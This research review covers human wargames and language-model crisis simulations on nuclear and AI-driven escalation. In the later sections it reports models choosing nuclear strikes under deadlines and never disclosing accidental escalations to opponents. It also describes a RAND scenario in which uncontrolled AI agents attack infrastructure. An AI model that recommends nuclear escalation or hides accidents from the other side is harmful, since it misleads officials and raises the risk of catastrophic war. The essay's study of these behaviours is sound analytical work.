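A survey experiment also uses random assignment, but each participant reads a short scenario alone and answers questions about it. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people cheaply, which lets them detect smaller effects. However, participants spend only minutes on the scenario, have no colleagues to talk them out of a bad idea, and give an opinion rather than make a decision. Both methods can help show whether a given change makes people more or less willing to escalate, but neither can estimate how likely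 a real war is.

### Confidence and unprovoked attack

Dominic Johnson, who had blamed many wars on positive illusions, tested the idea with colleagues in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Two hundred people each led a fictional country in a dispute with another player's country over newly discovered diamonds. Before starting, they predicted their rank among the 200 players. On average they expected to do better than most of the others, so they were overconfident as a group. Those with the highest expectations were more likely to launch an unprovoked attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Testosterone was related to expectations in the whole sample but not among men or women separately, so the researchers could not separate its effect from those of other sex differences.

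Because players stated their expectations before the game, they could not have invented them afterwards to justify an attack. But Johnson and colleagues measured confidence without manipulating it, so a combative temperament could explain both the high predictions and the attacks. The experiment supports a link between optimism and aggression, but it does not show how a technological lead would affect either, because no player faced a rival that suddenly gained a new capability.

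### Access to a rival's nuclear command system

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, created an advantage in one game, which they ran with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries and online. Most players (56%) had at least fifteen years of professional experience, 71% were American, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

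Each team played the cabinet of a country with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up a revolt in a disputed region, claims the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them preemptively. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, partly by choosing from a list of sixteen actions. The game took about three hours.

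The researchers varied access to nuclear command, control and communications, the systems leaders use to direct their nuclear forces. Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit, a tool that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such a tool against them. The remaining teams had either both the exploit and the vulnerability or neither.

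| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had the exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six of these teams had only the exploit and three had both. If the exploit had made no difference, each of the nine would have been about as likely to lack it as to have it, and the chance of all nine having it would have been about 1 in 500 (½ to the ninth power). The exploit therefore very probably mattered. The difference between six teams and three could easily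 be luck, and so could the difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario.

The teams' plans show how a cyber tool led to wider attacks. For the second scenario, 43 teams described counterforce campaigns, which aim to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Of these plans, 39 included a cyberattack on the neighbour's command system, and 19 combined it with other kinds of attack. One team with the exploit planned to cut off the neighbour's command system, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay had predicted something similar, reasoning that an attacker with access to an enemy network may soon lose it and so has a reason to bring in other forces while the access lasts.

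Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. They point out that players relied heavily on their own exploit and often played down the neighbour's, although the two descriptions were nearly identical. But one difference in wording weakens this argument. Players were told as fact that their own exploit had a high probability of success, but only that the neighbour *assessed* its exploit as likely to work, so a careful player could reasonably trust the first statement more. The teams without the exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. A little over 30% of them included a cyberattack on nuclear command in their second plan, although the organisers had told them they had no access.

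The vulnerable teams did not use their nuclear weapons early, although many theorists had expected vulnerable states to do so for fear of losing the ability to use them at all. Of the players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it had made them more restrained about nuclear use.

Some of this restraint may have come from helplessness, since several players said they doubted their weapons would work. Ordering a launch makes little sense if the enemy may already have cut communications with the weapons. A country that knows its weapons work today but expects to lose them next month has a deadline for using them, unlike the vulnerable teams in the game.

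To keep the ability to retaliate despite this vulnerability, some teams gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, and others planned to automate the launch decision. One team ordered its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to inform the neighbour of this order. A cyberattack could then have led to nuclear war without any further decision by a national leader.

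The exploit in the game was a deliberate worst case. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a tool this powerful is unlikely to exist unless the target has a highly centralised command system with few backups. Schneider (2026) has since made network design central to her account, arguing that centralised systems can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental use. On that view, a country with many independent lines of communication should tempt its rivals less than the country in the game did.

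### Threats that a machine carries out

The vulnerable teams wanted automation mainly for protection, but automation might also help a state make demands. A leader's threat to start a suicidal nuclear war is hard to believe because the leader would be afraid to carry it out, a fear that would not stop a computer. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether such a threat is more effective when a machine decides whether to start the war.

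The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants then read a second version, in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. Some read that Putin keeps control of the launch. The others read that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if they detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that British and American intelligence agencies confirm the system is on.

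Among 800 British adults surveyed in September 2023, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after the explicit threats. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Compared with a threat under Putin's control, an automated threat raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin also rose, from 10.9% to 20%.

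One sentence in the automated version may have exaggerated these effects, because it stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found automated threats more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy the threats was no longer statistically significant.

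In October 2024, 117 British members of Parliament read all three versions. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after the automated one. Automation had almost no effect on whether they believed the threat, but support for defying it was about 9 percentage points lower when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, with which nobody can bargain, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and 9 points represents only ten or eleven MPs.

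Denying Estonia missile and air support would be a real concession by a NATO member. But explicit threats also made the public more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A state that makes such threats might therefore win the immediate dispute but face a better-armed opponent later.

Both sides may also use automation as a signal during a crisis. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) report that players in a RAND war game set in East Asia changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and that the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The game did not test the reaction to a rival's sudden lead, because its forces already relied on autonomous systems. It also had no comparison group with human-operated forces, which might have escalated too. In an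 article that discusses the game, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that strategists must now consider machines deterring humans and each other, as well as humans deterring machines.

### Exercises about advanced AI

RAND's exercises on AGI come closer to simulating a capability shock. Participants usually play senior American officials advising the president in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In two of the exercises, players faced a rival's possible lead. One was about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, and the other was about a sudden loss of access to Chinese networks. In the first, players disagreed about whether to respond aggressively or seek an understanding with Beijing.

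In another exercise in the series, Robot Insurgency, players did not know who their enemy was. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs from spring 2025 with 50 participants in all. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. The two-hour session opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world.

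The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks, which would be hard to combine with an assertive response against China. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive options. They also looked for steps that would help regardless of who was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

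A government that blamed the wrong party in such a crisis could mobilise against the country whose help it most needed. The exercise cannot show how often officials would make that mistake. RAND designed the series to find out what information, tools and plans officials would want, so its notetakers recorded the discussion and did not measure the effect of changing one fact. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The results are best read as a list of the arguments that experienced people raise, not as evidence of which would win in a real meeting.

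Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and technology companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Players raced to develop AI, and the facilitators thought the races destabilising. Players repeatedly made international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are qualitative impressions, and some of the patterns may reflect the designers' own views, because the game is partly meant to teach participants about the difficulties of governing AI.

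The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to support experimental games about AI and nuclear decisions now, while policy can still change. The exercises on advanced AI show why this is needed, since they have the most relevant scenarios but the weakest comparisons.

### Players who held an advantage and players who faced one

Players who held an advantage generally escalated more than those who faced one. Only teams with the exploit used nuclear weapons, and the confident players in Johnson's game were the most likely to attack. Teams that had only the vulnerability were the least likely of the four groups to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, and British participants who faced the most explicit threats became more willing to give way. These results favour overwhelming strength over foreclosed options as an explanation of escalation.

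The vulnerable teams avoided one weapon but kept fighting for what they wanted. Across all groups in the second scenario, 85% of plans included air attacks and 78% included naval attacks, and few teams were willing to surrender the disputed region.

In the first scenario, teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with only the exploit. In the second, they used it more than any other teams, and some explained that they had to act because their own command system might already be compromised. Mutual vulnerability seems to have made teams more cautious while the crisis was mild and quicker to act once it was severe. Fear did contribute to escalation here, but in teams that also had the exploit.

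Schneider and colleagues' game also began after the neighbour had moved against the disputed region, and in the second scenario a nuclear attack seemed possible at any moment. The game is therefore a better test of how states use an advantage during a war than of whether an advantage would lead them to start one. To launch a preventive attack, players would have to break the peace themselves, and the players' dislike of using nuclear weapons first suggests that many would find this hard.

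Players also knew more than real leaders would. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common concern that AI will change how states perceive the balance of power and so cause inadvertent escalation. That concern is mostly about misjudging a rival, but in the experiments the researchers told players what each side had, or had intelligence agencies in the scenario confirm it. The RAND exercises left players less certain, but without a comparison group they cannot show how that uncertainty affected players' decisions.

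The players in the two experiments on nuclear threats could not bargain. Schneider and colleagues' teams had no live opponent, and in the other experiment, British participants could not make Putin a counteroffer. This made the groups easier to compare, since each faced the same behaviour from its adversary. But it also prevented players from offering an assurance, testing whether the other side would keep its word, or discovering that one concession led to another demand.

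### Would real leaders behave the same way?

The most common objection to this research is that decisions in a game have no real consequences. Players might take risks they would never take in office, or they might act more responsibly than usual because researchers are watching. Thomas Schelling recalled games so absorbing that participants began to treat the crisis as real, or as one that could happen. Even if he was right, comparisons between groups are more reliable than the overall rates. If playing a game makes every team equally reckless, the 9% rate of nuclear use is too high, but the difference between teams with and without the exploit may still hold.

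That defence fails if real stakes would affect one group more than another. A written description of a powerful weapon can easily make players feel strong, but it is much harder to make them feel the dread of leaders who think their country has only weeks left. Games may therefore underestimate escalation caused by foreclosed options.

Small samples are also a problem. Players decide as teams, so the 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* provide only 115 observations, and the four runs of Robot Insurgency are closer to four observations than to fifty. Language models can play the same crisis thousands of times, but this helps only if they behave like human players.

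Scenarios can also prompt the behaviour that researchers are looking for. Players who receive a handout about a cyber weapon may assume that the designers want them to use it. Even the teams that wrote in an exploit they did not have had received a handout that raised the idea of attacking the neighbour's command system, by telling them that they could not. A better test would give teams several new capabilities at once, some of them useless, and record which ones they chose.

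The last objection is that students and the public are poor substitutes for leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98% of the time. They also cite work that found larger gaps on nuclear issues, and their own results include one. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points in the first public sample but by less than one point among MPs, although the MPs also read milder wording. Public reactions may be a fair guide to how free leaders would be politically to make concessions, but they are a poor guide to whether leaders would believe a nuclear threat.

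Even the officials in these studies represent only some of the governments that matter. All the MPs were British, most of the players in the cyber game were American, and the participants in Robot Insurgency all played American officials. A test of how Chinese leaders would respond to an American breakthrough would need players who know how those leaders make decisions.

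## Crisis simulations played by language models

Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, are a tempting substitute for human players, who are scarce and busy. The choices models make also matter because officials may come to use these systems for advice. A simulation can show what a model would recommend even if the model works nothing like a human mind.

### Early studies and the comparison with experts

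In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries in war games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and that some developed arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model's decisions in a military crisis could change when the researchers reworded the prompt or reran it unchanged.

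In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the models in Lamparth's study as significantly more aggressive and adds that they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

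These results are a reason not to treat a model's rate of escalation as a forecast of what officials would do. Models might still help predict how a change in the crisis would affect officials' choices. A model could be more aggressive than a person in every version of a crisis and still react in the same direction when a researcher adds a deadline or strengthens the enemy. Testing this would require giving experts and models the same set of versions, and the larger simulations described below had no human players.

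### A nuclear crisis between two models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha, the aggressor in every game, had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), while State Beta had more army divisions (140 to 16).

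On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react until the next turn.

The models chose from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw only verbal descriptions, but each option also had a hidden score. All-out conventional war scored 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. After each turn, territory shifted towards the country that had taken the higher-scoring action, and a lead of five points ended the game.

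The game also produced accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The game disclosed the accident only to the model whose action it had replaced. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Models were prompted to consider telling the opponent, but no model did so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In a real crisis, a government would have a strong reason to explain such an accident if it expected to be believed.

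### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, when the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with a deadline. The median of the highest action it reached in each game was 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In deadline games it was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so.

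| Model | Games won against other models, open-ended | Games won against other models, deadline | Mean action score, open-ended | Mean action score, deadline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

On the last turn of one deadline game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind and had no later turn to recover. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The foreclosed-options explanation predicts this behaviour for a losing side facing a deadline.

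Deadlines barely changed how far the other two models escalated. Claude's median peak was 850 in both kinds of game. It won less often under deadlines, mainly because it lost all three of those games against GPT-5.2, which it had beaten in all three games without a deadline. A deadline could not have raised Claude's peak much, since the model was already threatening to destroy cities without one. The tournament therefore shows a large effect in one model and does not establish that deadlines make language models in general more aggressive.

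Even for GPT-5.2, the sample is small. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, the chance that all six would fall in deadline games is about 3%. That is suggestive, but Payne made many comparisons, and this result stood out among them. The mix of opponents also differed between the two kinds of game. Three of GPT-5.2's four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest player overall, while five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini, the weakest. The reversal against Claude suggests that the mix of opponents does not explain everything.

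### Deadlines or scenarios?

The larger problem is that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games. The open-ended games involved a test of an alliance or a rising power challenging a declining one, while those with deadlines involved a race for minerals, an expected nuclear first strike, a plot to overthrow the government and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

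Some of the deadline prompts also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons, so a model that escalated in these games may have been following a hint in its prompt. According to the first-strike prompt, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could finish its preparations. The prompt about the plot mentioned the nuclear taboo and then advised that "all options must be considered". In the standoff, Alpha's briefing told it to rely on nuclear deterrence because its conventional forces were weaker.

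The race for minerals is the fairest test of the deadline's effect, because its prompt did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played it twice, reached peaks of 450 and 725, and won both times. But the loser got nothing, so the high stakes could have mattered as much as the deadline. Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the game did not enforce the deadline. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in those rounds, although it was told in the prompt that survival depended on striking first. These rounds come closer to changing only the deadline, but Payne gives no counts for them and does not include the scenario in his list of open-ended games.

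The end of a game also removes consequences that would restrain a real leader. A model that uses a nuclear weapon on the last turn cannot suffer retaliation. After a real deadline, such as the date on which a rival's AI system enters service, an attacker still faces the consequences of what it has done. The game therefore probably exaggerates how much a deadline encourages escalation.

The accidents make GPT-5.2's behaviour look more extreme than its choices were. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but accidents turned both into attacks on cities. These accidents may also have improved its win record, because both happened on the last turn of games that it appears to have won. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

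### Strength, restraint and complacency

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power, by Payne's measure, and still lost all four games against other models. It usually did what it announced, and it announced restraint. From this record, its opponents came to predict that it would not use its advantage, so they kept pressing. Payne concludes that military capability does not benefit a side that others think is unwilling to use it.

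The tournament is a weaker test of nuclear superiority than this suggests. Alpha had by far the larger arsenal in every game and won 10 of the 18 games between different models, only slightly more than half. But Beta's much larger army may have offset Alpha's nuclear advantage. Alpha was also always the aggressor, so its record combines the effects of a larger arsenal, a smaller army and the task of attacking.

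Restraint might have worked better against opponents that had something to gain by stopping. In theory, restraint should reassure a rival that fears attack. In this game, though, each side could improve its position only by taking territory from the other, so a reliably peaceful opponent was an easy target. The result is much more relevant to a rival with unlimited aims than to one that wants security.

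Models that were winning sometimes underestimated how far a losing opponent would escalate. In the standoff scenario, Claude led by 3.98 points, with five needed for victory and two turns left, including the current one. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following it up, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won the game. In another game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff shortly before GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes.

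In these games, each of the two explanations of escalation applies to one side. The leader expected the other side to give way because of its advantage, but that advantage left the losing side with no good alternative to a desperate attack. Something similar can happen after a capability shock if the stronger state takes its rival's past restraint as permission to push further.

In a game against itself, playing a declining power, Claude wrote both that it could not afford to appear weak and that its larger nuclear arsenal gave it escalation dominance. But the prompt had already included the claim that backing down would signal terminal decline. Payne reports that reasoning about windows of opportunity appeared in every game about rising and declining powers, but Claude attributed one such phrase, "this opportunity may not come again", to the scenario. Statements that repeat a model's instructions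 are poor evidence of how it would reason without them.

### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to unconditional surrender. The models selected none of them in about 650 choices, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. The mildest option they chose, 45 times, was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation hard for models to learn, or that the models treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

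The rules offer a simpler explanation for why the models conceded so little. A model that made a concession would normally lose territory and get nothing in return. It could not sign an agreement, obtain a guarantee from a third party or trade one issue for another. The game also awarded no points for avoiding the costs of war, which are the main reason to settle in bargaining models of war. Several prompts warned that backing down would cause allies to defect or embolden rivals elsewhere. Human players who wanted to win under these rules might have conceded little as well.

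The rules do not fully explain the result. A minimal concession, described as a symbolic gesture of restraint, scored −5, while returning to the starting positions scored 0. The difference in territory would have been tiny, yet the models chose to return to the starting positions 45 times and never chose the concession. They could not see the scores, so they may have avoided the option because of the word "concession".

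Payne also found that the models de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of their opponents' 268 nuclear-level actions. For limited nuclear strikes and anything higher on the escalation ladder, the main text reports 18% and an appendix reports 14% (4 of 28). Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but testing whether they made any difference would require comparing these rates with the rate after conventional actions. A side that de-escalated while its opponent stayed high on the ladder would also lose territory, so the scoring rewarded standing firm.

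GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and often failed to carry them out. Claude issued 34 and carried them out more consistently. Yet opponents de-escalated at similar rates, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. The models wrote at length about each other's credibility, but credibility had little visible effect on how they responded to the next threat.

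### One decision at a time

Jensen and colleagues, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the AI company Scale AI, took almost the opposite approach, asking for a single recommendation in each case and repeating the question many times. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about nuclear escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons or stopping others from doing so. Varying the countries in the scenarios and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

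In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and the model advises the United States. Gemini recommended threatening nuclear retaliation. The reasons it gave were that the strikes endangered the American ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and that a nuclear first strike would be disproportionate.

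The share of responses that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these responses were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in less than 0.01% of its responses to the benchmark's escalation scenarios, but it reached the level of nuclear use in every deadline game it played in Payne's tournament. The same model can therefore look consistently restrained or willing to risk nuclear war, depending on the task. In the benchmark it advised on a new crisis each time, whereas in the tournament it played a leader who had to move repeatedly and might already be losing.

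The two studies also count differently. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but a game includes dozens of choices and is counted if even one is at the level of a limited strike or above. His appendix lists 28 such choices that were followed by another turn. Even if every last-turn choice had also been at that level, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices. Some of those would be threats to destroy cities, which count because they rank above a limited strike on his escalation ladder.

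One answer reveals little about a model, because the answer often changes when the prompt is repeated. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses. The variation between runs is another reason to be careful with Payne's tournament, where a different outcome in two or three games would noticeably change a model's record.

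Changing only the country named in the prompt had a large effect. Across all the models, the nuclear share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of the variation may reflect real policy. Pakistan, which had the second-highest share at 20%, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because they have no neutral standard to compare them with. An analyst who asks a model how a rival would react to an American breakthrough should still expect the rival's name to affect the answer.

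Multiple-choice questions leave out most diplomatic responses. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts and added "None of the above", the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms-control responses. All 14 of the arms-control answers proposed conditional cooperation. The sample is small and this last result covers only arms control, but it suggests that the lack of concessions in Payne's games is not a fixed trait of language models.

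### Threats to survival and suggestions of a nuclear strike

The benchmark includes a more direct test of what happens when a government is told that its survival is at stake. Each escalation prompt came in three versions. The first had no added sentences. The second said that the situation threatened the state's survival and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one with high-yield weapons. The third also mentioned a threat to survival but suggested a tactical strike instead. The table shows the nuclear share for the first version and the change, in percentage points, for the other two. Changes in bold are statistically significant.

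| Model | Share choosing a nuclear option, no added sentences | Change with threat to survival and strategic strike | Change with threat to survival and tactical strike |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 15.8% | **+8.3** | **+5.4** |
| GPT | 12.8% | **+4.2** | +2.7 |
| GLM | 20.9% | **+4.1** | +2.0 |
| Qwen | 14.4% | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| ERNIE | 7.9% | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| Claude | 9.6% | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini | 13.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
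| Llama | 10.3% | −0.5 | −1.3 |

Three of the eight models chose a nuclear option more often when the prompt added the sentences about survival and a strategic strike. DeepSeek's share rose by about half. The other five models showed no clear change, and the tactical version had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 again responded to pressure, but only by about four points, far less than its change in Payne's tournament would suggest.

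The experiment cannot show that foreclosed options caused these increases, because the threat to survival and the suggestion of a nuclear strike always appear together in the prompts. DeepSeek's increase of 8.3 points could come from the threat, the suggestion, or both. The suggestion might work simply by drawing attention to one of the options, as a handout about a cyber weapon can do with human players. To separate these effects, the researchers would need one version with only the threat and another with only the suggestion.

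Both altered versions include the threat to survival, so comparing them isolates the effect of the type of strike. Naming a strategic strike instead of a tactical one significantly raised the nuclear share for DeepSeek (by 2.8 points) and ERNIE (by 2.1 points). The difference was not significant for the other six models.

### Odds of victory and closing windows

An earlier experiment, reported in *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), varied both the chance of winning and the time available. It gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, five scenarios in which a major power considers a military intervention. Each scenario had seven features with two possible values each, making 128 combinations. The model responded to every combination 100 times in each scenario, for 64,000 responses, with a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average score was about 35.

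| Feature of the scenario | Average change in the score |
|---|---:|
| Domestic support of 65%, against 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory of at least 70%, against at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Universal international condemnation, against limited | −8.9 |
| High military deaths, against low | −7.6 |
| Severe economic shock, against modest | −6.5 |
| High civilian deaths, against low | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity closing soon, against stable for a year | +1.1 |

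On these figures, expected strength mattered far more than time pressure. The two largest factors also reinforced each other. Good odds of victory raised the score by about 31 points when the public supported the war and by about 15 when it did not.

However, the two windows differed much less than the odds did. The prompt said that the opportunity was "closing soon" but did not say that the country would be worse off afterwards, and a leader who misses a chance to invade may lose nothing. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether fear of decline encourages intervention, though it fairly tests the effect of good odds.

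Chupilkin then gave four other models one of the scenarios, about a war over spheres of influence. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closing window raised the score by 19 points, while good odds of victory lowered it by about 8. For GPT-4o, which almost always refused to invade, each factor added less than 2 points. Chupilkin suggests that Claude may have struggled with the scenario. Alternatively, the models may have recognised the scenario. It describes 190,000 troops gathered for winter exercises on the border of a country that has left the attacker's sphere of influence, which closely resembles Russia's position before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A model trained on accounts of that war might discount a promise of quick victory.

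Payne's results for GPT-5.2 suggest that closing options have more influence than expected strength, while Chupilkin's results for GPT-4o mini suggest the opposite. The models differ, but differences between the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Under Payne's deadlines, a side that was behind and did nothing was certain to lose. Chupilkin's prompts described a closing window but did not specify what would happen if a side waited.

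### Model, training text or scenario?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, object to calling such simulations war games. They argue that a war game is a way to study human judgement, including how players interpret information and persuade each other, whereas a game between language models produces data about language models. They accept that such data may be worth having, and they credit Payne with being more careful than the headlines about his work.

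Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation, which they present as plausible rather than proven. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. In public, governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials keep their doubts to private meetings that leave no written record, so a model trained on public text would learn the threats without the doubts.

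The benchmark fits their argument fairly well. All eight models recommended nuclear threats fairly often and nuclear use very rarely, which is how governments have behaved in public since 1945. Training text is a less convincing explanation for the differences between models, since they were presumably trained on much of the same strategic writing. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their patterns of answers. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

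Payne suggests that some of these differences come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. He thinks this training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure can overcome. The explanation fits the model's behaviour, including its tendency to limit nuclear strikes to military targets, but Payne notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it without details of the training.

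The designer's scenario has the clearest effect of the three, because researchers can observe it directly. When the task changed, GPT-5.2 went from almost never recommending nuclear use to reaching that level in every deadline game, without retraining. The model's tendencies and training text may still matter, but a rate of escalation describes a model in a particular task, so comparisons are more informative when all models face the same task.

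Human war games also depend on their scenarios, but the players draw on experience that the designer did not supply. Officials remember real meetings, know which orders their own armed forces might resist and expect to answer for their decisions. Beyond the scenario, a language model has only what it learned in training, and its written reasons may not be what produced its choice. Payne tried to reduce this last problem by making the models write their assessments before they chose, but a model could have chosen the same action without the assessment.

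Newer models may behave differently, and Payne limits the findings to the versions tested, as do Jensen and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of nuclear use in 86% of its games in the tournament, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The tasks were too different to attribute this improvement to the newer version. A proper comparison would run the same scenario on both models many times, with and without a deadline, and with and without a trustworthy offer of settlement. Expert human teams could then play the same four variants of the scenario, which would show whether people and models change their behaviour for the same reasons.

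Whether language models resemble people matters less for governments that plan to consult them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence which options reach those humans. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations 24% of the time on average. An official who asked only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different.

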